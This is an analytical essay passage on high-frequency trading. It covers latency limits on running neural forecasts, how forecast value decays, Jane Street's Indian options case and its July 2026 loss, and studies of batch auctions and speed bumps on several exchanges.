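The second layer has its own deadline. Suppose it has 230 microseconds to revise the thresholds after an event: 5 to receive and decode the message, 20 to update the model's inputs, 200 to run the model and 5 to pass the results to the chip. To run an ordinary network, a GPU has to read each of the network's weights, the numbers learned in training, at least once per forecast. A modern GPU can read about 3 terabytes a second from its main memory, or 600 megabytes in 200 microseconds. If each weight is one byte, the model can have at most 600 million weights, or 30 billion if there are 10 milliseconds to run it.

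A company that runs a chatbot can group many users' requests and read the weights once for all of them. HRT cannot do this, Dunning explained, because the market moves before a group can form. So a trading firm gets less computation out of each chip while the market is open, and has a strong reason to move computation into training.

### When a better forecast is worth a later arrival

The value of a forecast falls as other traders act on the same information. Suppose it halves every *h* seconds. A model that delays the order by *d* seconds then needs an expected profit per trade 2^(*d*/*h*) times as large to make up for the delay. The table shows the improvement needed for two delays.

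| Time for the forecast to lose half its value | Improvement needed for a 200-microsecond delay | Improvement needed for a 10-millisecond delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 microseconds | 300% | no realistic amount |
| 1 millisecond | 15% | 102,300% |
| 10 milliseconds | 1.4% | 100% |
| 1 second | 0.014% | 0.7% |
| 1 minute | 0.0002% | 0.01% |

Most of the London races fall near the top of the table, where no plausible improvement in the model makes up for the delay. Almost any improvement makes up for it when the forecast lasts a minute. XTX's original choice made sense for positions it held for ten minutes, but would have been disastrous for latency arbitrage.

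Language models are at the other end of the trade-off. According to Khoury, they are good at predicting a minute ahead but too slow to profit from their predictions. By the same formula, a one-minute delay would halve the value of such a forecast.

The table slightly overstates the slower firm's results, because late orders also get a worse selection of trades. Suppose a slow firm expects to make 0.30 cents a share and finds 40 percent of the offers still available, for an average of 0.12 cents per attempt. A fast rival that makes 0.10 cents a share and succeeds 90 percent of the time averages only 0.09 cents. But the offers still available are the ones that faster firms have declined, perhaps for good reason. If the slow firm makes less than 0.225 cents a share on them, the rival does better.

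A market maker that quotes a new price 200 microseconds late also loses its place in the queue and may stay behind everyone else for as long as that price lasts.

### Small edges and simple models

Dunning said a good model might, for example, predict the direction of a share price correctly 50.1 percent of the time. If gains and losses are the same size, a trader with that accuracy earns an average of 0.2 percent of a typical price move, or a hundredth of a cent per share if that move is 5 cents. When the spread is one cent, buying at the offer costs half a cent more than the midpoint, which is fifty times that gain.

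The expected gain from a forecast this weak therefore doesn't cover the cost of an ordinary purchase. It is more useful to a market maker, which already collects the spread and can use the forecast to adjust its quotes slightly or cancel one that looks likely to lose money. A real model's forecasts are also more reliable at some times than at others, and a firm can wait for the better ones. But because forecasts are weak on average, large market makers' profits still come from a mixture of prediction and being paid to trade, in proportions that only the firms know.

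Weak signals are also hard to tell from luck. It takes about a million independent predictions to distinguish 50.1 percent accuracy from coin-tossing at the usual confidence level. A fast firm trading the shares of thousands of companies may make that many predictions in a day. A fund that makes one prediction a month for each of 3,000 companies' shares would need almost 28 years, or longer if the shares tend to move together.

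The best argument for simple models is that a complex model can fit accidental patterns in past data, and its users may not understand why it trades as it does. For *The virtue of simplicity* (2020), the sociologist Kristian Bondo Hansen interviewed people who use machine learning in trading and found that they prized simplicity. XTX also warns, in its slide presentation *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Market Making*, that a network powerful enough to learn anything can learn pure noise.

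In Young Cho, a researcher at Jane Street, compared simple models with deep learning in Signals and Threads' *Finding Signal in the Noise* (2025). With a handful of data points, Cho would choose something like a linear regression. Deep learning becomes worthwhile when there is a lot of data and many inputs that affect one another. When something unprecedented happens, such as the pandemic, researchers who understand why a pattern exists may be able to guess how it will change and adjust a few numbers in a simple model by hand. They can't easily do this with a large network.

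The choice between simple and complex models therefore depends largely on the number of useful observations, and short-term trading produces far more of them than long-term trading. In *Foundation Models for Automated Trading*, Khoury describes training on market data equivalent to trillions of tokens, the units of text that language models process. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because neighbouring market events are closely related and old ones lose their relevance, but it is still far more than anyone has for predicting next year's share prices. Hansen's interviews and HRT's switch to large networks are compatible if the interviewees and HRT were predicting over different periods.

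### How much of the 2026 record came from volatility

The firms' latest profits are poor evidence of how good their models are. Davies's *Traders who got $2m in 2025 are doing even better in 2026* attributes the profits to "the right kind of volatility". When prices swing up and down without going far in either direction, a market maker running a fairly simple program could buy from anxious sellers as prices fall and sell to eager buyers as they rise, earning the spread and often profiting from the next reversal as well.

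The quarterly figures support this explanation. Citadel Securities earned about $3.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 29 percent more than a year earlier. Its nine-month total implies that it averaged at least $5.8 billion a quarter in the first half of the year. The third-quarter figure was at least 40 percent below that average, presumably not because the firm's models had become worse. HRT's second quarter accounted for more than half of the roughly $21 billion that Bloomberg reported in November for 2026. Hedgeweek linked that quarter's record to the war in Iran and violent swings in AI shares.

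Quantitative hedge funds had a miserable year by comparison, according to Davies, even though they recruit the same kinds of mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists as the market makers. Their losses are evidence against the idea that sophisticated forecasting is profitable everywhere. They are weaker evidence about market makers with short horizons, because hedge funds usually hold positions for longer, have fewer observations to learn from, and pay the spread more often than they collect it.

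XTX's growth is somewhat better evidence for large models, because it has continued through both calm and turbulent years since 2015. A proper test would compare market makers that trade the same assets in the same months but have very different amounts of computing power. The firms' secrecy makes that almost impossible for an outsider.

### Computing power as a barrier to entry

In its slides, XTX calls the computing power that deep learning requires a "massive barrier to entry". It expects fewer market makers to survive, and warns that markets could become fragile if only a few firms can compete on the main trading venues. XTX has an interest in making this argument, because it has spent heavily on computers and potential competitors who think they can't catch up won't try. But XTX also acknowledges in the slides that bigger models and more data bring diminishing returns, which does not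 serve that interest.

Other firms are spending heavily on computing power. HRT agreed a multiyear deal worth billions of dollars with the cloud company CoreWeave in August 2026, according to Channel Insider's *Hudson River Trading Expands CoreWeave Partnership in Multibillion-Dollar AI Deal* (2026). It trains models inside a Norwegian mountain and has considered making its own chips, which Odd Lots' *Inside Hudson River Trading's Blistering Token Burn* discusses. But this spending does not prove that the machines are worth the money. GPUs may give no lasting advantage once rivals have them too, as happened with the cables and towers of the latency race.

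Quadrature, a London quantitative fund, is an awkward case for XTX's argument. It made $8.7 billion in trading profits last year, according to Hedgeweek's *London quant fund Quadrature generates $8.7bn in trading profits*, while XTX's revenue was about $5.2 billion in 2025. McMurray lists Quadrature with 2,000 GPUs, less than a tenth of XTX's number. The chips may differ in power, and the businesses are not identical, but a firm evidently does not need 25,000 GPUs to make billions from trading.

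New firms can also rent computing power, as Citadel Securities does. Dunning gives a broader and more convincing account of the barrier to entry. A newcomer has to collect and store enormous amounts of data, train models, run them quickly beside the exchange and control the risks. It also needs people who can do all of this at once, and a firm with money can buy the machines sooner than it can build that experience. A weakness in any part can waste the work done on the others.

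If XTX is right that few firms will remain, the events of August 2007 strengthen its warning about fragility. The remaining firms will train similar kinds of networks on mostly the same public quotes and trades. They may reach similar positions without copying one another, and try to close them at the same time.

### Whether a forecasting model plans or models its opponents

A price forecaster only estimates where the price will probably be a minute from now, given recent events. That price depends on what other traders do, so a good forecaster has to learn regularities in their behaviour. It might learn that a series of equal-sized purchases usually continues, without representing the pension fund making them or the fund's reasons for buying.

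This is a weak kind of opponent modelling. The training data show what happened when other people traded, but not how they would have responded to an order that the firm never sent. Suppose a network has learned that prices tend to rise after a large buy order appears in the book. A rival could post such an order without meaning to trade, sell to the network's owner at the higher price, and then cancel. This is called spoofing and is illegal in the United States. A program that modelled the rival's motives could allow for it in advance, whereas a forecaster has to have seen enough examples in training, or its owner has to notice the losses and retrain it. A model can be trained to withstand opponents without reasoning about them, so HRT's models may not reason about theirs, even though Khoury describes them as having to act "against adversarial participants".

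Longer trades involve more planning. Dunning said that when HRT wants to build a position over several days, it can use its short-term forecasts to choose when to buy. A person or a program has to decide how much to buy in total, how quickly, and when to stop. The system then looks further ahead than a single order, but it can divide a purchase into well-timed pieces without anticipating a rival's strategy.

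Firms do model other traders explicitly when they know who those traders are. Cho gave the example of a pension fund buying a large amount of an index fund. On an anonymous exchange, a market maker sees one purchase after another and has to worry that the buyer knows something it doesn't. If the pension fund asks for a price directly, the market maker can see that the trade is routine and offer better terms. Knowing who the customer is can be worth more than a better prediction about an anonymous one, and it takes far less computation. XTX expects more trading to move to direct relationships like this.

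## Jane Street's move into longer and larger positions

The pension fund in Cho's example was buying an index fund. Cho works at Jane Street, a New York firm that built its business on trading such funds. Jane Street now earns more from trading than any Wall Street bank. It also borrows billions of dollars and owns stakes in AI companies that it may keep for years. If success in trading leads a firm to adopt a longer horizon and seek more capital, Jane Street is a good firm to study to find out why.

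### Pricing a basket

Jane Street started in 2000 and became known for trading exchange-traded funds. These funds hold a basket of shares or bonds, and their own shares trade on an exchange throughout the day. Certain trading firms can deliver the basket to the fund and receive new fund shares, or do the reverse. When fund shares cost more than the basket, a firm can buy the basket, swap it for fund shares and sell them, but it has to know what the basket is worth.

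The value of a fund share can be hard to work out. Suppose a fund in New York holds Japanese shares, and at Tokyo's closing prices one fund share was worth $50.00. By mid-morning in New York, futures on a Japanese index have risen by 1 percent and the yen has fallen by 0.4 percent against the dollar. If the basket moves exactly with the futures, a fund share is now worth 50.00 × 1.01 × 0.996, or $50.30. If past data show that this basket rises only 0.9 percent for each 1 percent on the futures, the share is worth $50.25. On an order for 200,000 shares, the difference is $10,000, and a market maker can't make up for a wrong estimate by answering a microsecond sooner.

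A market maker that sells those shares to a customer might buy futures as a temporary hedge and wait for Tokyo to open before buying the basket. It then carries a position of about $10 million for most of a day, which requires capital. Speed matters more for a fund whose basket trades at the same time as the fund itself, as when traders race to trade S&P 500 funds against futures.

Jane Street was therefore never purely a speed firm. Its history shows what a firm that was already good at pricing did with its profits, but it is not an example of fast, simple programs turning into slow, elaborate ones.

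### Revenue and what it includes

In 2023 Jane Street had net trading revenue of $10.6 billion, about the same as the year before, according to The Star's *Jane Street scores US$10.6bil in trading haul* (2024). Its owners had $21.3 billion of equity in the business, and it was borrowing more to expand. In 2025 it took in $39.6 billion, 11 percent more than JPMorgan, its nearest rival, with only 3,500 employees, as Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) reported. It made $15.5 billion of that in the last quarter. It set another record in the first quarter of 2026, taking in $16.1 billion, according to 凤凰网's *罕见爆仓，华尔街巨头巨亏1000亿，发生了什么？* (2026).

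These totals are a poor measure of how well the trading programs did. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*, point out that the 2025 figure includes gains on long-term investments. According to Bloomberg, rising valuations of stakes in private companies had lifted profits. Such gains can raise revenue even if no program trades better, and there is no public breakdown of how much they contributed to the total.

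### The Indian options case

The most detailed public description of Jane Street planning over several hours comes from a regulator's accusation. In 2024 Jane Street sued Millennium, a hedge fund company, for allegedly misusing Jane Street's secret strategies for Indian options. Press coverage of the lawsuit prompted the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) to look at the trades. On 3 July 2025, SEBI accused Jane Street of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares, and temporarily barred it from the market. SEBI issued the order before hearing the firm's defence.

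A call option is a right to buy at a fixed price, and a put option is a right to sell at one. A trader who sells calls and buys puts on an index profits if the index falls. In its order, reproduced in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), SEBI stresses that the options market was much larger than the market in the shares. On 17 January 2024, when Bank Nifty options expired, options trading was equivalent to 353 times the trading in the index's 12 shares. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, but only 4,675 traded all three of the largest shares in the index. Most option traders were relying on prices set in a much smaller market.

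SEBI alleges that Jane Street used this difference as follows that day. The sums come from Moneylife and the index levels from Global Trading's *SEBI draws the line between trading prowess and market manipulation*.

1. In the morning, Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth (about $500 million) of the bank shares and their futures. The index rose from 46,574 to a high of 47,177, or by 1.3 percent.
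2. While the index was up, it sold calls and bought puts. The resulting bet against the index was equivalent to 321 billion rupees, more than seven times the value of its purchases.
3. Later in the day, it sold 53.7 billion rupees' worth of the shares and futures, which pushed the index down.
4. It lost about 0.6 billion rupees on the shares and futures and made 7.35 billion on the options.

With those positions, a 1 percent fall in the index costs about 0.4 billion rupees on the shares and earns about 3.2 billion on the options. SEBI described the same pattern on 14 other days. It alleged that on a few more days the firm traded heavily late in the day to move the closing level, which determines what expiring options pay. It put the unlawful gains at 48.4 billion rupees, or $570 million. Jane Street's total profit in India from January 2023 to March 2025 was $4.3 billion, according to Fortune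 (2025), so the alleged gains were roughly an eighth of that.

Arbitrage, an innocent motive, could explain at least part of the trading. When the market opened on 17 January, option prices implied an index level more than 500 points above the level implied by share prices, according to *More than arb*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net. Anyone who sees such a gap can buy the cheap shares and sell the expensive options, and enough buying will raise the index. The index rose about 600 points that morning, not much more than the gap.

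However, ordinary arbitrage needs two sides of about equal size, and here the options side was seven times as large. A source told Risk.net that the firm was running several strategies at once. If one of them was based on a prediction that the index would fall, that could explain why the options side was larger. Jane Street also could not have matched its options with shares alone, because total trading in the 12 bank shares that day was only 292 billion rupees. The day's totals are consistent with either account, so choosing between them would require the timing of individual orders and evidence of what the firm's traders intended.

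Jane Street denied manipulation before India's Securities Appellate Tribunal (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). It also argued that earlier reviews by the exchange and by SEBI had found no evidence of it (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). SEBI would presumably respond by pointing to the warning letter that the exchange sent on SEBI's instructions in February 2025. SEBI says the firm was still running very large option positions that May.

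The firm deposited the disputed sum in escrow on 14 July 2025, and SEBI lifted the trading ban a week later (Kansal, *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap*, 2025). Since then, the legal argument has been mostly about documents. Jane Street wants order logs that identify the traders on the other side, and SEBI considers those names irrelevant because it has not alleged collusion. On 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on that request, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). It had not ruled on the manipulation charge, and SEBI said it was still investigating.

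If SEBI is right, Jane Street planned hours ahead across two markets and relied on how more than a million option traders would react to the index. This would require much more modelling of other traders than forecasting prices does, and it would be illegal. Jane Street says the profits came from comparing related prices, as in its fund business. In its order, SEBI accuses four companies in the group, which leaves open whether people or programs devised the trades.

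### Stakes that last for years

Jane Street's longest positions are investments in businesses. According to Doherty and colleagues, it was an early investor in the AI developer Anthropic and in CoreWeave, the cloud company that supplies Hudson River Trading. It also invested in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner founded to bet on AI. eFinancialCareers' *Morning Coffee*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Jane Street invested $2.5 billion in the fund and that the stake was worth $10 billion at its peak in 2026.

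In August 2026, Jane Street issued $14.6 billion of bonds to large investors, mostly to replace its existing debt of about $11 billion. The deal cost $200 million and will add $200 million a year in interest, according to Financial Times figures cited by eFinancialCareers. In return, Jane Street no longer has to publish its profits and losses, but it had to tell the new lenders about July to sell the bonds.

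### The loss of July 2026

Jane Street lost about $15 billion that month, its first month of negative trading revenue since 2016. The loss was almost as large as the first quarter's record revenue and equal to about 70 percent of the equity its owners had reported for 2023. A decade without a losing month had given little indication of how much the firm could lose in a bad one, just as Virtu's daily record could not rule out a rare disaster.

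AI shares fell sharply in July. Situational Awareness had borrowed heavily against its holdings, and when its lenders demanded more collateral, it had to sell most of its listed shares to Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund company, at a discount of about 10 percent. Sen (2026), in *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness*, attributes Jane Street's whole loss to its exposure to the fund, but that exposure seems to explain less than half of the $15 billion. The fund fell by about 67 percent in July, according to The Next Web's *Situational Awareness ran two auctions at once*, so a $10 billion stake would have lost about $6.7 billion. The Wall Street Journal's estimate was similar, at up to $7 billion.

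More than half of the loss must therefore have come from elsewhere. The Journal attributed the rest to Jane Street reducing its other AI-related holdings, presumably while prices were falling. Doherty and colleagues' source mentioned bad bets on Asian shares, and the firm confirmed losses on Asian companies outside AI in a memo to employees. According to the memo, as reported by 华尔街见闻's *“AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！*, the firm lost largely on the same group of trades that had done very well in the second quarter.

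Jane Street usually buys put options to protect against sharp market falls, but they helped less than expected because prices fell gradually over the month, according to Hedgeweek's *AI sell-off and Situational Awareness exposures sees Jane Street take $15bn July*. Suppose a firm holds a share worth $100 and each week buys a one-week put that lets it sell the share at 10 percent below its price when the firm buys the put. If the share drops to $62 in a day, the put pays $28. If the share falls by 9 percent a week for five weeks, it also ends at about $62, but every put expires worthless. The terms of Jane Street's options are not public, so this example shows only how such a hedge can fail. A market maker that hedges each trade within seconds does not have to predict the path of prices over a month.

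Reports differ on what period the remaining revenue of more than $40 billion covers. 凤凰网 says the past twelve months, while Reuters and Bloomberg, both citing people familiar with the results, say 2026 to date. Some of the confusion may come from the phrase "in the year to Friday", which eFinancialCareers uses and which can mean either period.

According to the memo, revenue after the loss was about 25 percent below its late-June peak. If that refers to revenue accumulated since January, the peak was about $60 billion and about $45 billion remained, which fits the calendar-year reading. The second quarter alone would then have brought in roughly $44 billion, nearly three times the record first quarter. Trading programs are unlikely to have improved that much in three months. Much of the gain probably came from rising prices of assets the firm already owned, and the firm lost part of it in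 July.

Turner Batty, a Jane Street partner, wrote in the memo that the firm had closed many of the positions responsible for the losses and was also taking less risk elsewhere. He wrote that "trading seems more profitable than ever" in its short-term strategies. He was reassuring staff after a terrible month and had reason to sound optimistic, but nothing reported about July contradicts him. The losses came from positions the firm had held for weeks or longer.

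It is also too early to conclude that the long positions were a mistake. Jane Street said its stake in Situational Awareness was flat for the year and still in profit since it first invested. Under the 4/S² rule, a slow strategy needs years of evidence even if its returns are independent. These returns were far from independent, since many of the positions rose together in the spring and fell together in July, so judging them will take even more evidence.

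### When the best strategy is full

A firm may hold positions for longer simply because its short-term strategies, like Medallion's, can't absorb more money and it needs another use for its profits.

Suppose a short-term strategy using *K* billion dollars of capital earns a yearly profit, in billions, of

*K* − 0.025*K*².

Suppose the first dollar in a short-term strategy earns 100 percent a year, and each billion dollars added lowers the return on the next dollar by 5 percentage points. If the firm can expect 10 percent a year from long-term investments, it should stop adding to the short-term strategy at $18 billion, where the next dollar earns 10 percent in either place. At that size the strategy makes $9.9 billion a year, an average return of 55 percent.

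Suppose the firm starts with $18 billion and its owners leave all the profits in. After one year it has $27.9 billion, of which $9.9 billion, or 35 percent, is in long-term investments. After two years it has $38.8 billion, more than half of it in long-term investments. The fast strategy is still far more profitable per dollar, and the firm's trading programs need not have changed, even though its holdings make it look like a firm turning from fast trading to patient investment.

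The owners could also take the money out, as Renaissance did with Medallion. Two very successful firms responded to a similar limit in opposite ways, which is strong evidence against any general rule that winning at trading leads to ever larger positions. Jane Street is also only one case, and a biased one, because it attracts attention partly for having expanded.

Jane Street's borrowing is harder to fit into this explanation. A firm with more money than its best strategies can use does not need to borrow for them. It might still borrow if it expected its second-best investments to earn more than the interest, and in the example a loan at 7 percent would add to expected profit. But the firm would have to repay the loan even after a month like July. Alternatively, the short-term business may still have room to grow. Customers who want to trade large blocks of a bond fund need a market maker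 that can hold them, and Doherty and colleagues report that the refinancing would help pay for technology and for expanding the firm's trading strategies. Each explanation may be true of a different part of the firm. Separate accounts for short-term trading and long-term investments would show which matters more, but the new bonds make it less likely that anyone outside the firm will see such accounts.

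### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

High-Flyer, a Chinese quantitative fund company co-founded by Liang Wenfeng, managed roughly 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) at its height in 2021 and bought thousands of NVIDIA chips to train models for trading. In 2023 Liang set up DeepSeek, which develops general-purpose language models, and High-Flyer paid for it with its trading profits. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it released a reasoning model that rivalled much more expensive American ones.

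Trading had given High-Flyer money, computers and engineers who could use the computers efficiently, all of which were useful for research that might take years to succeed, if it ever did. But High-Flyer's trading programs did not have to start trading over longer horizons to make this research possible. Liang decided to spend the profits on AI research, though another owner could have bought property.

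### Whose horizon became longer

At Jane Street, too, the clearest examples of a longer horizon involve decisions by people. Situational Awareness had employed a former Jane Street worker, and Rob Granieri, whom Bloomberg's *Jane Street's Mysterious Trading Billionaire Is Smashing Records* (2025) calls the last founder still at the firm, attended Aschenbrenner's wedding. These social ties do not prove how the investment came about. But partners negotiate stakes in hedge funds and private companies, and these stakes have no order book for a program to trade in.

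Jane Street's pay system also protects long-term positions from the competition its trading programs face. According to eFinancialCareers, pay depends on the whole firm's results, not on individual profits. Money from short-term trading can therefore support a long-term position through a bad month, and the people who chose it can keep their jobs. This gives good long-term ideas time to work, but it also lets poor ones continue for longer.

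The Asian shares are harder to classify because the memo, as reported, does not explain why Jane Street bought them. The firm may have used models that forecast weeks ahead, or its traders may have had a view about those markets. If it used models, then the move to longer positions came partly from its research as well as from its owners. Hudson River Trading's positions of several days are a better-documented example of research leading to longer positions.

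## Exchanges that changed the rules on speed

Most exchanges rank orders by price-time priority and process them one at a time, but a few have changed these rules. If speed is profitable only because of these rules, changing them should reduce the profits from reacting first but not the profits from better forecasts.

### How a batch auction turns arrival times into prices

A frequent batch auction replaces continuous trading with a rapid series of small auctions, for example one every tenth of a second. Each auction works like this:

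1. During the interval, the exchange collects new orders and cancellations without showing them to other traders.
2. When the interval ends, it adds up how many shares buyers want and sellers offer at each price.
3. If supply and demand cross, it executes all the trades at the single price where they cross.
4. It publishes the result and carries unfilled orders over to the next auction.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) gives an example from Taiwan. Buyers want 20 shares at 10.00 Taiwan dollars and more at lower prices, while sellers offer 50 shares at 10.00 and more at higher prices. The exchange trades 20 shares at 10.00, and 30 remain for sale at that price.

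Suppose a market maker is offering fund shares at $500.01 when the futures price jumps and a share becomes worth $500.05. With a tenth of a second between auctions, it will usually have time to cancel. If it doesn't, and five rivals each bid for its 100 shares, the highest bid wins. The rivals bid the price up to about $500.05, so the market maker loses almost nothing and nobody gains by arriving first.

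If only one firm predicts a price rise, it still makes a profit in a batch auction because no one bids against it. Batch auctions therefore remove most of the reward for reacting quickly to public news but keep the reward for a forecast that others have not made.

Speed still matters just before an auction closes, and critics object that traders will race to that deadline. How often speed matters depends on the interval between auctions. A firm with a 46-microsecond lead, typical in the London races, benefits from it only when news arrives in the last 46 microseconds before an auction. If news arrives at random, about one item in 2,200 falls in that window when auctions run every tenth of a second, but nearly half do when auctions run every 100 microseconds. An exchange can make deadline races rare by choosing a long enough interval, though investors then wait longer to trade.

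### Delays and who gains from them

An exchange can also keep continuous trading and add a speed bump. Suppose a sniper's order arrives 50 microseconds before the market maker's cancellation.

A symmetric delay holds both messages for the same time, so the sniper still wins by 50 microseconds. It helps only orders that the exchange itself can reprice during the delay.

An asymmetric delay holds orders that would trade immediately but lets cancellations through. With a 3-millisecond delay, a market maker can easily cancel an outdated quote before a sniper trades against it, which helps firms that post quotes and hurts snipers. The delay can also hurt an ordinary investor, because a market maker that sees the investor buying elsewhere has time to withdraw its offer.

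Under a randomised delay, the exchange holds each message for a different length of time. If it holds each of two competing messages for a random time between 1 and 3 milliseconds, a sniper with a 50-microsecond lead wins only about 52 percent of the time. Slower firms gain, but a sniper can improve its odds by sending several copies of the same order.

Khapko and Zoican studied spending on speed in an experimental market in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019). According to Le Moign's *Securing Passive Liquidity* (2024), they found that an asymmetric delay reduced that spending by about 20 percent and a longer one reduced it further, while a symmetric delay made no difference. Even with an asymmetric delay, the first sniper to get through the delay gets any quote that its owner has not cancelled. The studies of real exchanges discussed below did not measure firms' spending on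 speed or research.

### Taiwan's move to continuous trading

Until 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange was the only large stock exchange that traded mainly through batch auctions, which it held every five seconds. On 23 March 2020 it switched to continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues compared its 100 largest stocks with similar stocks in South Korea, where the pandemic also arrived early. Their data covered the three months from November 2019 and the three months from May 2020, which left out the worst of the market turmoil.

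The effective spread, the cost of trading immediately, has two parts. Price impact measures how far the price moves against the market maker in the 15 seconds after a trade, so it rises when traders trade against more stale quotes. The realised spread is the remainder, which covers the market maker's other costs and profit. The table gives the averages in basis points and the change relative to Korea after adjusting for volume, volatility and trade size.

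| Measure | Batch auctions | Continuous trading | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price impact | 4.7 | 8.4 | +36.4% |
| Realised spread | 17.7 | 15.1 | −10.9% |
| Effective spread | 22.4 | 23.5 | +5.1% |

Continuous trading thus made it riskier to post quotes, as the theory of latency arbitrage predicts. The evidence that investors paid more is weaker. The adjusted changes in the two parts roughly cancel out in basis points, which is hard to reconcile with a 5.1 percent rise in their sum. In the least-traded third of the stocks, trading costs did not change reliably.

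Volume rose by 5.8 percent relative to Korea, and Indriawan and colleagues attribute the increase to latency arbitrage. The abstract of a later version, on the University of Technology Sydney's seminar page *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (2022), makes the same claim more firmly, stating that arbitrage volume rose by more than other volume fell. But the 2021 version had no data on individual traders, so it measured liquidity rather than which firms prospered.

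Taiwan's transaction tax also makes a boom in sniping less likely. Sellers pay 0.3 percent of a share's value, or 0.15 percent if they are market makers. After the switch, the midpoint of the best bid and offer moved by only about 0.04 percent on average in the 15 seconds after a trade. A firm that bought at a stale price and resold at once would therefore need an unusually large price jump to cover the tax. Some of the traders hitting stale quotes may have been investors who wanted the shares anyway. Lin, an employee of the exchange, writes in *Regulatory Trends of High-Frequency Trading in International Markets* that high-frequency trading in Taiwan has not reached the scale seen in Europe and America.

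Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) draws the opposite conclusion from the same switch. It compares the year before with the year after, using Hong Kong as the control. The number of shares on offer within five price levels rose from about 600,000 to 1.3 million. Indriawan and colleagues found slightly fewer shares after the switch, but they counted only those at the best prices, so both results can be true.

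The firm's other figures are less convincing. It calculates a 15 percent gain in volume because trading grew by 95 percent in Taiwan and 80 percent in Hong Kong, but the relative gain is only about 8 percent (1.95 divided by 1.80). It estimates spreads from how much prices moved over two minutes, which also depends on the amount of news. On that measure, volatility fell by 18 percent relative to Hong Kong, while Indriawan and colleagues, using daily price ranges, found a 5.4 percent rise relative to Korea. Citadel Securities also has a strong interest in continuous trading.

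Before the 2020 switch, Taiwan held auctions every 5 seconds, an interval fifty times as long as a tenth of a second. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the market had already improved when the exchange cut the interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014. The 2020 switch ended the batch auctions, but it also removed a wait that may still have been too long, so it cannot show how well much more frequent auctions would have performed.

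### IEX's 350 microseconds

The American exchange IEX delays all incoming and outgoing messages by 350 microseconds. The SEC approved it as a stock exchange in June 2016 over strong opposition from Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and BATS, another exchange operator (Fortune, 2016).

The delay protects pegged orders, whose prices IEX keeps tied to the best prices on other exchanges. When those prices change, IEX can reprice the pegged orders while a sniper's order is still waiting. The SEC gave this explanation in its approval notice, which Themis Trading quotes. The delay doesn't protect a market maker's ordinary quote, because IEX also delays the market maker's cancellation. Charles Jones, a finance professor at Columbia University, complained to the SEC that IEX applied the delay "in a discriminatory fashion", according to International Business Times.

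Hu, an SEC employee writing in a private capacity, studied what happened when IEX became an exchange. Markets Media reported that spreads narrowed in the stocks where traders were most likely to encounter the delay. Le Moign puts the effect at 1.8 to 2.9 basis points, or about 3 percent. But IEX had already been using its delay since 2013, when it was still a private trading venue. When it became an exchange in 2016, its quotes gained protection under Rule 611 against trades at worse prices on other exchanges. Hu's result may therefore owe as much to a new competitor as to the delay.

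Zhu (2022), a doctoral dissertation, offers somewhat better evidence that the delay itself helped. Market quality improved more for more volatile stocks, as one would expect if the delay prevented sniping. A very similar delay at NYSE American had a very different effect, which Zhu attributes to a few design differences. Both studies measured market quality, and neither shows whether the advantage shifted from fast traders to better forecasters.

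### A random delay in Canada

TSX Alpha, a small Canadian exchange, introduced a random, asymmetric delay in 2015. It held most orders for 1 to 3 milliseconds but exempted those that could only be added to the order book and met a minimum size. An investor buying on several exchanges at once could not time the orders to arrive together. Market makers on Alpha could see the purchases elsewhere and cancel their offers before the delayed order arrived.

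Alpha's delay gave an advantage to market makers that were already fast. It was of little use to slow ones, because a market maker has only a few milliseconds to notice a trade elsewhere and cancel its quotes. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that fast liquidity providers on Alpha made larger profits at the expense of other liquidity providers and of the market as a whole. Of these rule changes, Alpha's provides the most direct evidence of who prospered.

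The effect on investors is disputed. Chen and colleagues estimated that spreads widened by 0.6 basis points, according to Le Moign. A Canadian regulatory study posted on Mondo Visione compared Canadian stocks with similar American ones and found no material change in trading costs across the market. The average trade became about 75 percent larger on Alpha and 5 percent larger across all Canadian exchanges.

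In July 2023 Alpha replaced the random delay with a fixed one of 1 millisecond, so that investors could time their orders again. In its own analysis, TSX (2023) reports that institutions traded 87 percent of the shares they tried to trade on Alpha, up from 75 percent. Prices moved against market makers more often after a trade, and for shares priced above $1, Alpha's share of the volume offered at the best prices fell from 11.7 to 10.5 percent. Over the following six weeks, Alpha's share of Canadian trading rose from 7.2 to 7.8 percent, so the random delay had evidently protected market makers more than was good for Alpha's business.

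### Eurex's protection for posted quotes

A rule change at the German derivatives exchange Eurex provides a simpler test of an asymmetric delay. In June 2019, Eurex began imposing a 3-millisecond delay on orders in French equity options that would trade immediately. Le Moign compared trading there during 2019 with trading on Euronext, which offered many of the same options without a delay.

Quoted spreads on Eurex fell by 15.9 percent, but effective spreads fell by only 0.6 percent, so investors who traded saved very little. Volume fell by 5.1 percent. A rough indicator of high-frequency trading fell on Eurex and rose on Euronext, which suggests that some fast traders moved there. But the data did not identify the traders or show what kind of firm replaced them.

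The comparison between exchanges also raises doubts about what narrowed spreads. For options that traded on both, spreads narrowed by 8.5 percent on Eurex and by 7.2 percent on Euronext. Le Moign suggests that competition between the two may have extended the benefit to both, but something else that year might have narrowed spreads on both. For options that traded only on Eurex, the indicator of fast trading fell but liquidity did not change. If driving away snipers had been enough to narrow spreads, spreads on those options should have narrowed too.

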